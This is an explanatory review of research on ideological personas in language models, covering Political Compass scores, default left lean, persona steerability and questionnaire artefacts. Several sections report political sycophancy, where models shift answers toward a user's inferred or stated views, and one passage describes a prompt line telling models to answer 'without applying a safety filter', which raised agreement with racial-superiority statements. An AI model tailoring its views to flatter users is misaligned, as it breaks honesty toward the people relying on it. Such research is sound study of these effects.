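# Ideological personas in language-model agents and the amplification of political bias

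## What is an ideological persona, and what does it mean to amplify a bias?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. A short instruction is enough to make it write as a pirate, a physics teacher or a trade unionist. An ideological persona is an assigned identity that states or implies a political outlook. Most of the models that researchers have tested lean to one side even without an assigned identity, so a persona may reveal that lean, strengthen it, or fail to overcome it.

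### How a prompt assigns a persona

A chat model takes input from the user's messages and from a system prompt, which is text that the operator (the company or person who runs the product) places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put their personas in the system prompt, with wordings such as "Adopt the identity of" followed by a description, because this worked better than putting them in the user's message. The persona is added text that every later word from the model depends on. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

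The simplest ideological persona is a party label. For example, a prompt might read, "You are a lifelong conservative voter. Answer as this person would." In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used both short labels like this one and longer versions of several sentences that spell out the persona's economic and social principles.

A biography can imply a political outlook without mentioning politics. An example is "You are 58, own a hardware shop in a small town, sing in the church choir and coach the under-12s." Most readers would guess how this person votes, and a model trained on human writing has learned the same guesses. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 synthetic descriptions of this general type. One described a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Another described a community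 organisation seeking legal help against water privatisation, which makes its politics fairly clear, so the line between stating an outlook and implying one is blurry in practice.

The operator can also supply a sample of the person's writing instead of a description. For example, they could paste in forty of a neighbour's old posts ("Third bus cancelled this week, and they want to cut the route AGAIN") and ask for the next one in the same voice. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) call a persona built from one person's data "individualised", as opposed to a demographic persona (a set of group traits) or a character persona (somebody famous). Their method took more resources than prompting because they trained a separate copy of a model on each person's survey answers. The system prompt included no information about that person except a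 country.

People assign personas to models for ordinary reasons. Survey researchers want cheap stand-ins for human respondents. Teams that label data, for instance by marking posts as hateful, want the range of judgements that a mixed group of people would give. A student can practise debating an opponent who holds the other view, and companies want assistants that suit each user. People also assign personas to agents, which are models set up to act over several steps by using tools, posting, debating or analysing data. Anyone who fills a simulated social network with agents has to give them different personas, or they will all sound much alike.

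Researchers noticed early that personas have side effects. Bernardelle and colleagues cite 2023 work by Deshpande and colleagues as evidence that personas can make a model's output more toxic. Gupta and colleagues then tested four models with 19 personas on 24 sets of reasoning questions. In ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did significantly worse on at least one set than a plain "human" persona. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected model, but 42% of its personas also did significantly worse on at least one set.

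### The Political Compass Test and the default lean

Much of the research on political personas relies on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that has been online since 2001. Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each of its 62 statements, with no neutral option. Its makers regard left and right as essentially a measure of economics, so they add a second, social scale. The result is a point on a square whose economic axis runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and whose social axis runs from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

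The website keeps its scoring formula private, but Debevc and colleagues recovered it by submitting 372 random answer sheets and working back from the scores. In their reconstruction, 18 statements count only towards the economic axis, 43 count only towards the social axis, and one counts towards neither. Some research teams use the same statements but score them on their own scales, so a −0.9 in one paper may be more extreme than a −3 in another.

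A model's default lean is the political position its answers show when it has no persona. On this test it usually falls in the left-libertarian quarter. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek and found that all of them were economically left and socially libertarian. On a scale from −1 to +1, their economic scores ran from −0.57 to −0.92 and their social scores from −0.25 to −0.81. Not every answer follows the lean. In the largest of the Gemma models that Debevc and colleagues examined, about 70% of the answers pointed left or libertarian, where chance would give 50%. The smallest Gemma scored near the centre only because its answers were nearly random with respect to the content, and random answers average out to the middle.

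Other tests give mostly the same result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in April 2026. All six leaned left on all three. One questionnaire consisted of 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had already asked Americans. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 most partisan ones. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play scenarios instead of a questionnaire and scored eight models from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

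The main contrary evidence comes from Switzerland, where voters decide concrete policies in referenda. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models both the abstract questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice site, and real referendum proposals. On the Smartvote questions, the models showed the usual pattern of agreeing more with parties further to the left. On the referenda, they agreed most with two centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83–94% of proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. The default left lean is therefore well established for abstract political questions, but much less so for decisions about particular laws.

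### Where the lean may come from

Training text is the most obvious possible source of a model's political bias. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and sorted the documents by political leaning. Most documents had no leaning, but among those that did, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. The team also compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with those in the data, and found an average correlation of 0.88. That is high, but each correlation was calculated from only eight points, and the team says it does not establish a cause.

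*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that earlier work had found to be to the right of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia copy adopted the views of left-wing users more readily than those of right-wing users, by 13.1 percentage points. In the Grokipedia copy, the gap was −1.2 points, effectively zero. The experiment shows that training on political text can shift a model's politics, though it measured how readily the copies adopted users' views, not their default political lean.

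The explanation that Debevc and colleagues call dominant attributes the lean to a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. If the raters hold mostly Western liberal values, the model moves towards those values. But later training probably strengthens the lean, or makes it easier to measure, more than it creates it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) used three methods besides political tests, and all three showed a very mild left lean in base models, which have not yet been through this stage. Ceron and colleagues likewise found that the base version of OLMo 3 already took the same sides as the finished one. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that base models scored near the centre on political tests while finished chatbots scored left. However, the base models often answered incoherently,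 and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from random ones, the same problem as with the smallest Gemma.

Another possibility is that the aims of training are themselves politically loaded. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, which grade answers during training, on datasets meant to teach only truthfulness. The reward models still tended to lean left, though the datasets themselves may have a political slant. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that the standard goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness overlap so heavily with left-liberal principles that a model cannot fully meet them and stay neutral. This argument is conceptual, and it will not persuade a reader who thinks conservatives care just as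 much about honesty and harm.

Törnberg and Schimmel question how much of the lean is the model's own. When they opened partisan Pew questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share on which the models gave the Democratic answer fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. The matching progressive opening changed the share far less. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. On this account, part of the default lean comes from models fitting their answers to an imagined left-leaning academic, because such people are the likely source of survey questions.

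### Amplified compared with what?

Amplifying a bias means producing a slant larger than some baseline. Researchers use at least three baselines, often without specifying which one.

One baseline is the same model without the persona. Löhr and colleagues define a persona's effect as the difference between the model's results with and without it, which is easy to measure because it needs only a second run of the test. The weakness of this baseline is that a prompt without a persona still isn't blank, as the result about imagined askers implies.

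A persona can also be compared with the people it imitates. Berdoz and colleagues compared their trained agents with 18 real candidates in the 2023 Swiss elections, who had answered the same questionnaire. On average, the agents were more centrist and more conservative than the candidates, an error one would not expect from the usual default lean. Such a comparison requires real people's answers to the same questions, which nobody has collected for most personas.

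The last is the agent's own starting point, which matters when a model acts over many steps. *PoliticsBench* tracked its models through four stages of role-play. They moved an average of 0.6 points on the 200-point scale, and Grok moved the most, 8.4 points to the right.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a model scores −3 on the economic axis with no persona. An operator assigns it the persona of a progressive activist, and its first answers score −5. After a long debate with other agents, it scores −6. Real progressive activists average −7 on the same test. The bias at −6 is amplified by three points compared with the model without a persona, and by one point compared with the persona's first answers. It is not amplified compared with real activists, because it is one point milder than their average.

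The word "amplify" is even harder to apply when a persona runs against the model's default lean. If a conservative persona moves the same model from −3 to +2, its answers have shifted five points and ended up closer to the centre than they started. If real conservatives average +5, the persona also falls three points short of the people it imitates. One observer could fairly report a large persona effect, and another a persistent left lean. The useful term here is steerability, which means how far and how reliably a prompt moves a model towards the position the prompt's writer intended.

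### Revealing a slant and obeying an instruction

If an operator asks a model to play a conservative and it gives conservative answers about tax, it has followed instructions. This shows that the model can be steered, but it is little evidence of any slant of its own. A persona can reveal such a slant only when the output contains political views or prejudice that the prompt did not ask for.

The clearest case involves physical disability. When asked directly who is better at mathematics, ChatGPT-3.5 replied that physical disability makes no difference. But when Gupta and colleagues gave it the persona of a physically disabled person, it often declined to answer mathematics questions and cited the disability. Its average score across 24 sets of questions was 33% below that of an able-bodied persona. The instructions told the model to match the persona's abilities but did not specify them,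 and the model used a stereotype. Political labels had a similar effect. A Trump supporter persona scored 27% lower than an Obama supporter persona on questions about ethics.

When a prompt gives the model only a biography, nearly all of the political content comes from the model, because the prompt supplies none. Löhr and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash moved towards the authoritarian right when the prompt described it only as a person of white ethnicity. This shift came from a learned association between a group and a set of opinions, which is distinct from the model's default lean. Determining whether the association is also exaggerated requires comparing the model's answers with those of white respondents on the same test.

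Some cases are hard to classify. The opening "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, not the model, but a model could easily take it as a request for conservative content. Törnberg and Schimmel think the opening works mainly by changing the model's guess about what the asker wants to hear. They point out that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80 across six models), whereas a model following an instruction against its own commitments should resist. This argument seems weak, because models that simply obeyed would all end up in roughly the same conservative place, and those that started further left would have further to go. The 75% figure for the unidentified asker is better evidence because that condition included no instruction, though it relies on models' reports about their own guesses. Törnberg and Schimmel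 acknowledge that some instruction-following is almost certainly part of the effect.

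## How far does a persona move a model's political answers?

Bernardelle and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question, with three linked studies on seven models that anyone can download. Four are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three are large, with 70 billion or more. The personas came from PersonaHub, a public collection of short descriptions written by language models.

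Each model answered all 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each of the 200,000 personas, giving 12.4 million answers. It then repeated this twice with a political label added to every persona description. In total, the seven models gave about 260 million answers. The software accepted only the test's four responses, so no model could refuse or hedge.

### Personas without a label

In the first study, Bernardelle and colleagues used the descriptions unchanged. They divided the compass into a grid, and their main measure was coverage, the share of squares containing at least one persona. Coverage ranged from 14% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 35% (Llama-3.1-8B) among the small models and from 37% (Qwen2.5-72B) to 49% (Llama-3.1-70B) among the large ones.

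These figures make the personas look more varied than they were, because one persona in 200,000 is enough to fill a square. The average distance between a persona and the centre of its group better describes a typical case. On axes 20 points long, it was 1.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 1.4 points for the 70-billion one. So the larger Llama covered more of the compass, but its typical persona was no further from its group's centre. In the Qwen family, both coverage and average distance rose with model size.

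In all seven models, most personas stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, where the models' answers already fell by default. Bernardelle and colleagues checked whether this was because PersonaHub contains too many left-leaning characters. They used 20,000 personas from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a collection designed to match real-world distributions, and the results were broadly the same. An ordinary biography usually moves a model's answers by a point or two and seldom takes them out of the quarter they started in. The study cannot show whether real people with those biographies would be more spread out, because no real people took the test.

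### Adding a political label

For the second study, the researchers added a political label to the start of each description. "A retired Olympic athlete" became "a right leaning authoritarian retired Olympic athlete" in one version and "a left leaning libertarian retired Olympic athlete" in the other. The table shows the average change compared with the same personas without a label. Positive numbers are shifts to the economic right or towards authoritarian answers.

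| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
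| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

A political label moved the models' answers far more than a biography did. With the right-authoritarian label, the large models' answers moved by a quarter of the economic axis and a third of the social axis. Few real products would use labels this blunt, and Bernardelle and colleagues treat them as a test of how far a model's answers can move, not as an example of normal use.

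The right-authoritarian label moved answers much farther than the left-libertarian one. In Llama-3.1-70B, it moved them 4.6 times as far on the economic axis and 3.8 times as far on the social axis. The ratios were 5.8 and 3.6 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 3.1 and 2.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. A check on GPT-5.1, a commercial model, showed the same imbalance, but it used only 100 personas and the researchers compared the results by eye.

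### Weaker response to the left, or less room to move?

These ratios could mean that models respond more weakly to left-wing cues than to right-wing ones, which would be a political bias in steerability. They could also mean that models respond equally well to both but start so far to the left that a left-wing label can shift their answers only a little.

Rough arithmetic supports the explanation that the model moves less toward the left-libertarian end because it has less room there. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores for a Qwen-2.5 model without a persona in English, Spanish and French, all between −6.0 and −6.7 on both axes. That leaves about 4 points to the left or libertarian end of the scale and about 16 to the opposite end. If a label moved the model by the same fraction of the available room in each direction, it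 would move it about four times as far toward the right or authoritarian end, which is close to the ratio Bernardelle and colleagues measured. The match is only approximate, since a model playing 200,000 characters does not start from exactly the same place as a model playing none, and few real left-libertarians would score −10.

The spread of the personas is also consistent with this. In Llama-3.1-70B, the personas' average distance from the centre of their group fell from 1.4 points to 0.7 with the left-libertarian label, as it would if they were nearing a limit. With the right-authoritarian label, it rose to 2.3.

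In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly on seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words each, with a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version of four positions: economically left, economically right, libertarian and authoritarian. They had the models answer 70 questions ten times per persona and scored the results on scales from 0 to 100.

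The extreme right-wing persona moved the models' answers 52 points from their starting point, while the extreme left-wing persona moved them 38 points. But the left-wing persona's answers ended 8 points from the left end of the economic scale, closer than the right-wing persona's answers came to the right end, which was still 11 points away. Six of the seven models had started on the left, so the left-wing persona had less room to move them, and its smaller shift probably doesn't reflect a weak response to left-wing cues.

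Lack of room explains less on the scale from authority to liberty. Without a persona, the models averaged about 56, where 0 is full authority and 100 is full liberty, so both ends were almost equally far away. Yet the extreme authoritarian persona moved them 50 points, to about 6, while the extreme libertarian persona moved them only 29 points, leaving them about 15 short of the end. Bućan and colleagues correctly stress that every persona moved the answers in the intended direction, but a difference that large from a nearly central start needs another explanation. The personas themselves may provide it. They share a template and a range of lengths, but nothing guarantees that the authoritarian text, which contains the phrase "control as salvation", is exactly as forceful as the libertarian one.

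So the economic asymmetry seems to result mostly from where models start, while starting positions may not fully explain the social asymmetry. A model that started in the centre on both axes would allow a cleaner test.

In the same experiment, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on the economic axis with the extreme left-wing persona than with the stronger but not extreme version. This suggests that the end of the scale is not the only limit on how far a persona can move a model's answers. Bućan and colleagues do not know why this happened, but mention safety training and defects in the prompt or questionnaire as possibilities.

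### The small models that moved the wrong way

Three of the four small models moved right on the economic axis when Bernardelle and colleagues labelled their personas left-libertarian. Lack of room to move left can explain why a model moves only slightly left, but not why it moves right. The strangest result came from Qwen2.5-7B, which moved further right on this axis with the left-libertarian label (+2.83) than with the right-authoritarian label (+1.59).

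An earlier study by the same group makes this result look fragile. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (2024), by Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, tested the same four small model families with the same collection of personas. In that study, the left-libertarian label moved Mistral 2.18 points and Zephyr 1.99 points to the economic left, while Llama and Qwen hardly moved. The economic effect of this label changed sign between the two studies in all four models. The right-authoritarian label had the intended effect on both axes in every model in both studies. This suggests that small models reliably follow the right-authoritarian label, but that their economic response to the left-libertarian one depends on details of the set-up that nobody has identified.

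Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that small models may recognise the label but lack the capacity to reflect economic nuance. That could explain a weak response, but not why three models moved in the same wrong direction. One possible reason is the word "libertarian", which in American politics usually suggests low taxes and free markets. A small model could respond to that word and ignore the "left leaning" before it.

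The label may also have made the models disagree with nearly everything. Debevc and colleagues found that agreement counts as right-wing on nine of the test's 18 economic statements and as left-wing on the other nine, so someone who disagreed with all of them would score near the centre, which is to the right of where these models start. Most of the social statements express an authoritarian view, such as support for the death penalty, so someone who disagreed with all of those would score as libertarian. Blanket disagreement would therefore move the models towards the economic right and social libertarianism, which is how the three models moved. This is speculation, but someone could check it against the models' answers, which Bernardelle and colleagues have published.

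### Occupations and interests

In the third study, Bernardelle and colleagues tested whether the subject of a description has a political effect of its own. They sorted the 200,000 descriptions by similarity of meaning into 15 groups, such as history, business, sport, software, farming and music. They then compared each group's position on the compass with that of the personas as a whole, using two Llama models and two Qwen models.

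Personas in the history group were further left economically than average, and those in the business group were further right. Personas in the politics and law group spread towards two opposite corners, right-authoritarian and left-libertarian. In both model families, these differences were more pronounced in the larger model.

The differences came from a small number of statements, mostly about economics, rather than from a general drift on every topic. History personas were more likely than average to agree that corporations need environmental regulation, that it is sad to see drinking water sold as a branded product, and that land should not be bought and sold. Business personas agreed less with the statements about water and land, and more with the view that people who refuse work should not expect society's support. Giving a persona an occupation also seems to give it a set of opinions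 on the issues that people associate with that occupation.

Some PersonaHub descriptions mention politics outright, so the study does not quite show that a job title alone changes a model's politics. The history group, for example, includes a history student interested in anarcho-syndicalism, whose answers would pull the group to the left whatever politics models associate with historians. Separating the effect of the job from the effect of the political hints would require deleting the hints and running the test again, which Bernardelle and colleagues leave to future work. Löhr and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a non-political trait can be enough. They found that Gemini moved towards the authoritarian right when the prompt described it only as a white person.

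These associations may be accurate, since people in different occupations do differ politically. Nobody has measured whether models exaggerate the differences, which would require comparing their answers with those of real historians and business owners on the same 62 statements.

### Size and newer models

Larger models appear easier to steer in the table, and Debevc and colleagues found the same within the Gemma and Qwen families. But Bernardelle and colleagues warn against treating this as a scaling law, a regular relation between a model's size and its behaviour. Their study contains only two direct comparisons between a small and a large model of the same generation. In Qwen, the right-authoritarian label's economic effect more than tripled with size, from 1.59 to 5.55 points. In Llama it barely changed, from 4.52 to 4.67, although the social effect nearly doubled. Developers may also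 train their large models differently from their small ones, so training could explain differences that seem to come from size.

*Political Plasticity* (2026), by Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, gives more reason for caution. The team wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, then compared each model's answers under left-wing and right-wing prompting. They tried three methods:

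- a short instruction in the system prompt to answer from a left or right position;
- the same instruction plus the left or right position on nine issues, such as immigration and gun control;
- no instruction at all, but four political questions in the user's message, already answered from the left or the right.

The system prompts had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, and spelling out the nine positions hardly helped. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The answered examples worked better, moving most models, mainly on economic questions. In a follow-up with one to nine examples, the effect grew steadily with the number of examples.

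Then the team reversed the questions, so that "yes" meant the less liberal answer. A model that had adopted a left-wing or right-wing position would have kept it. In most models the political shift changed direction, but Gemma 2 and the two GPT-5 models passed this check. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on similar questionnaires. A simpler possibility is that the examples had changed how readily the models answered "yes". The last round mixed both kinds of question in six languages. The GPT-5 models adapted as expected in every language, while Llama-3.3-70B hardly moved in English.

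That last result seems to conflict with the table, in which the same Llama model moved by 5 to 7 points under the right-authoritarian label, but the two experiments set different tasks. Bernardelle and colleagues named an extreme identity and told the model to answer as that person. In their last round, Bianchi and colleagues gave no identity and left the model to infer a political position from nine answered questions. A model can be good at the first task and poor at the second, so it is risky to describe a model's steerability without specifying the kind of prompt used.

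A detailed persona in the system prompt appears to have a large effect on the political answers of recent commercial models. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, the choice of persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political spectrum. The low figure for models is more informative, because a model that refused to adopt the personas would have raised it.

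### A persona for the model and facts about the user

A prompt can also describe the user instead of the model, as Törnberg and Schimmel's "As a conservative Republican" opening did. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adjusts its answers towards a user's apparent views.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of cue with the same 450 short news items, each prepared with some evidence for a left-wing view and some for a right-wing view. One item reported that stricter air-quality rules had increased both investment in renewable energy and costs for manufacturers. The model wrote a short opinion on the item, and a panel of three models, two of which were also among those tested, scored the opinion from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

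One track of the experiment tested 13 models without a persona and varied the information they received about the user. The prompt included a profile of the user as one of nine American political types, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a first-person statement of the user's opinion on the item, both, or neither. The profile alone shifted all 13 models towards the views expected of such a user. Stated opinions shifted most of them too, but the models that responded most to profiles tended to respond least to opinions. Kimi K2.5, among the most sensitive to profiles, moved away from the opinions users stated. Both cues together produced a smaller shift than the sum of their separate shifts.

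In the other track, five of the models also received a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona of their own. The persona had a clear effect on the models' answers, accounting for roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. But it had almost no effect on how far a user could move those answers, accounting for at most 1.3% of the variation.

In Fu and colleagues' results, the effects of the persona and the user on a model's answer roughly add up. Suppose, for example, that a model scores −1 on a news item, and −4 when the user is a progressive. If the same model scores +4 with a conservative persona, a progressive user should still lower that score by about 3 points, to +1. A fixed persona will therefore probably not stop an assistant from shifting its answers towards its users' views.

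The experiment has some weaknesses. Fu and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was writing for a user with the given background, so some of what they count as sycophancy may be a reasonable reading of the task. Models also assigned the scores, which correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) on a sample of 100 responses. The main finding compares conditions that share these problems, so it probably still holds.

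In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built 2,700 user profiles by combining political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and put questions from national election surveys to eight recent models. Telling a model that the user was liberal rather than conservative changed its answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, while the other four traits had very small effects. When a model is given a persona instead, a non-political trait such as ethnicity can be enough to move its answers. A plausible reason is that a model has to fill in a white person's opinions to answer as one, but not to answer a question from one.

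Users' wording can reveal their politics even when they don't describe themselves. In the same study, the researchers swapped politically loaded terms, for example "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", and kept the rest of the question the same. The model changed which side of the issue it supported in 16.9% of these swaps for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed commercial models.

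The two kinds of cue are harder to separate in products that store information about their users. ChatGPT lets people write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, and it can save facts from past chats. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used these features to give ChatGPT either Republican-style or Democratic-style opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers for the Republican-style user, and "democracy" and "global" in answers for the Democratic-style user. The answers for an account with no stored opinions were most similar to those for the Democratic-style user with custom instructions. With so few questions, some of these differences could be chance. Still, the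 study shows how a political slant can carry over from one conversation to the next without anyone writing a persona.

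## How much of the measured shift comes from the test itself?

Most of the shifts described so far are differences between scores on multiple-choice questionnaires. When a prompt changes a model's score, the model may have taken up a different political position, or it may have reacted to something trivial, such as the order of the options. To separate the two, Debevc and colleagues gave each model the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in hundreds of ways and measured how much each detail of the presentation affected the results.

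The eight models came from two families, Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion). Each model took the test with no persona, with a persona from each corner of the compass, and with a centrist persona. Each prompt configuration set the language, the introduction to the test, the wording of the instruction, the labels and order of the options, and the length and wording of any persona. With a persona, there were 134,400 possible configurations. The team sampled 300 for each condition, spread evenly so that each of the 14 languages came up about 21 times.

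In the main experiment, Debevc and colleagues recorded the probability that a model assigned to each of the four answers, without having it write anything, then calculated the average score those probabilities imply. The results therefore don't depend on which answer a model happened to pick on one occasion.

### Why a score near zero does not show moderation

The team scored the answers with its reconstruction of the test's hidden formula. It fitted the formula to 322 of 372 random answer sheets and predicted the scores of the other 50 to within about 0.003 points.

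Only 18 statements count towards the economic axis, compared with 43 for the social one, so each economic statement carries more weight. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, and the social score by only 0.47. This makes the economic score noisier, because when someone answers at random, each statement adds to the variance of the total in proportion to the square of its weight. Eighteen times 1.11 squared is about 22, and 43 times 0.47 squared is about 9.5, so the economic variance should be a little over twice the social one. Using the exact weights, Debevc and colleagues got variances of 3.91 and 1.54.

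These variances correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so one set of random answers will often land two points from the economic centre. In Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment, the typical persona without a political label was only 0.8 to 1.6 points from the centre of its group, depending on the model.

Over many completed tests, random answers average zero on both axes, because two of the four options for each statement move the score one way and two move it the other. A model that always picks the first option also averages zero if the researchers reverse the order of the options in half the runs, because it strongly disagrees with everything in one half and strongly agrees with everything in the other. Without the reversal, Debevc and colleagues calculate that this model would score zero on the economic axis and 4.36 points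 from zero on the social axis. They give the direction as authoritarian, which looks like a slip, since rejecting mostly authoritarian statements should produce a libertarian score.

A score near zero can therefore come from a moderate model or from one whose answers have nothing to do with the statements. Debevc and colleagues distinguished the two by looking at individual answers. The smallest Gemma, whose answers were nearly random, chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80% of the statements. A moderate model would not answer this way, but the strong answers cancelled out and left a score near zero.

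The centrist persona reduced the largest Gemma's share of "strongly" answers on economic statements from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left, compared with 71% without a persona. So the persona made the model's answers milder but not much more balanced. There is also no reason to treat a score of zero as the average voter's position, because the statements have hardly changed since 2001 and what counts as centrist differs between countries.

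The test is also unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the statements by hand and found that 36 express a right-wing or authoritarian view and only 20 a left-wing or libertarian one. A respondent who tends to agree with statements will therefore score further to the right. This makes the usual left-libertarian result more convincing, at least for models that tend to agree.

In one introduction, Debevc and colleagues told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models answered in free text, this line moved their social scores 0.6 to 3.1 points in the authoritarian direction. It raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale, and with a statement about astrology by 1.2 steps. The line probably made the models readier to agree with any statement, which can look like a political shift because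 most of the social statements are authoritarian.

### Uncertainty and sensitivity to wording

A model's score can vary for two reasons. The model may be unsure, so that it spreads its probability over several answers to the same prompt. Or it may be sensitive to the prompt, so that its average answer changes with the wording. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, separates the two:

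Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the score on one axis and s is one prompt configuration. The first term, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy, is the variance of the score within each configuration, averaged over all configurations. The second term, prompt sensitivity, measures how much the average score differs between configurations. The team then divided prompt sensitivity into a part for each factor it had varied, such as language or option order, and a remainder that no single factor explained.

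Suppose a model's score averages −3 with one wording and −1 with another, with a variance of 1 under each. The first term is 1. Each average is one point from their midpoint, so the second term is also 1, and the total variance is 2. Half of it comes from the model's uncertainty and half from the choice of wording.

Many researchers set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its answers, to zero, so that it always gives its most probable answer. This removes the first term, uncertainty, and makes the results look stable, which can mislead. A small change of wording that would only have shifted the probabilities slightly at a higher temperature can now flip the answer completely. Debevc and colleagues found that in the four largest models, lowering the temperature left the total variation roughly the same but moved much of it from uncertainty to prompt sensitivity, especially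 in Qwen.

Language was one of the largest outside influences, often moving scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and their order also had measurable effects. Compressing the larger models to run on cheaper hardware made the least difference. Changing the language moved the personas on the compass but usually kept their arrangement, so a left-libertarian persona in Slovenian was still closer to its English counterpart than to a right-authoritarian one.

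### Which persona effects remain

Explicit ideological personas moved the larger models much further than any of these details did. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. Those figures are averages over many languages and wordings, so the test's quirks cannot explain the 14-point gap between the two personas. They could more easily explain the one-point shift that a biography without a political label tends to produce, especially if the researchers used only one prompt.

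The larger models separated the personas more clearly. They also shifted further when a persona was described in several sentences rather than with a short label, but the longer descriptions made no difference in models below 8 billion parameters.

The authoritarian-left persona was the exception. Across all models except the smallest Gemma, an average of 74% of the economic answers were left-leaning, as intended, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Gemma scored above chance on the social answers, at 53%. The models rarely refused to answer. A search for refusal phrases found them in just 0.04% of the written explanations for these social answers.

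The explanations suggest that part of the problem lies in the test. With this persona, the largest Gemma rejected the principle of an eye for an eye, arguing that offenders should be rehabilitated and that crime has social roots. It also rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity. The test counts both answers as libertarian, but a committed communist who wanted a one-party state might well give them too, since the test measures authoritarianism partly through views on retribution and race that belong to the authoritarian right. Debevc and colleagues list this mismatch as one possible cause, alongside gaps in the training data and the effects of safety training, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them.

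### Does a ticked box predict what a model writes?

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", so Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that questionnaire scores are a poor guide to what users see. Of the 12 earlier papers they found that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice. They then tested ten models without forcing a choice. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one for about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 invalid answers the team read, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

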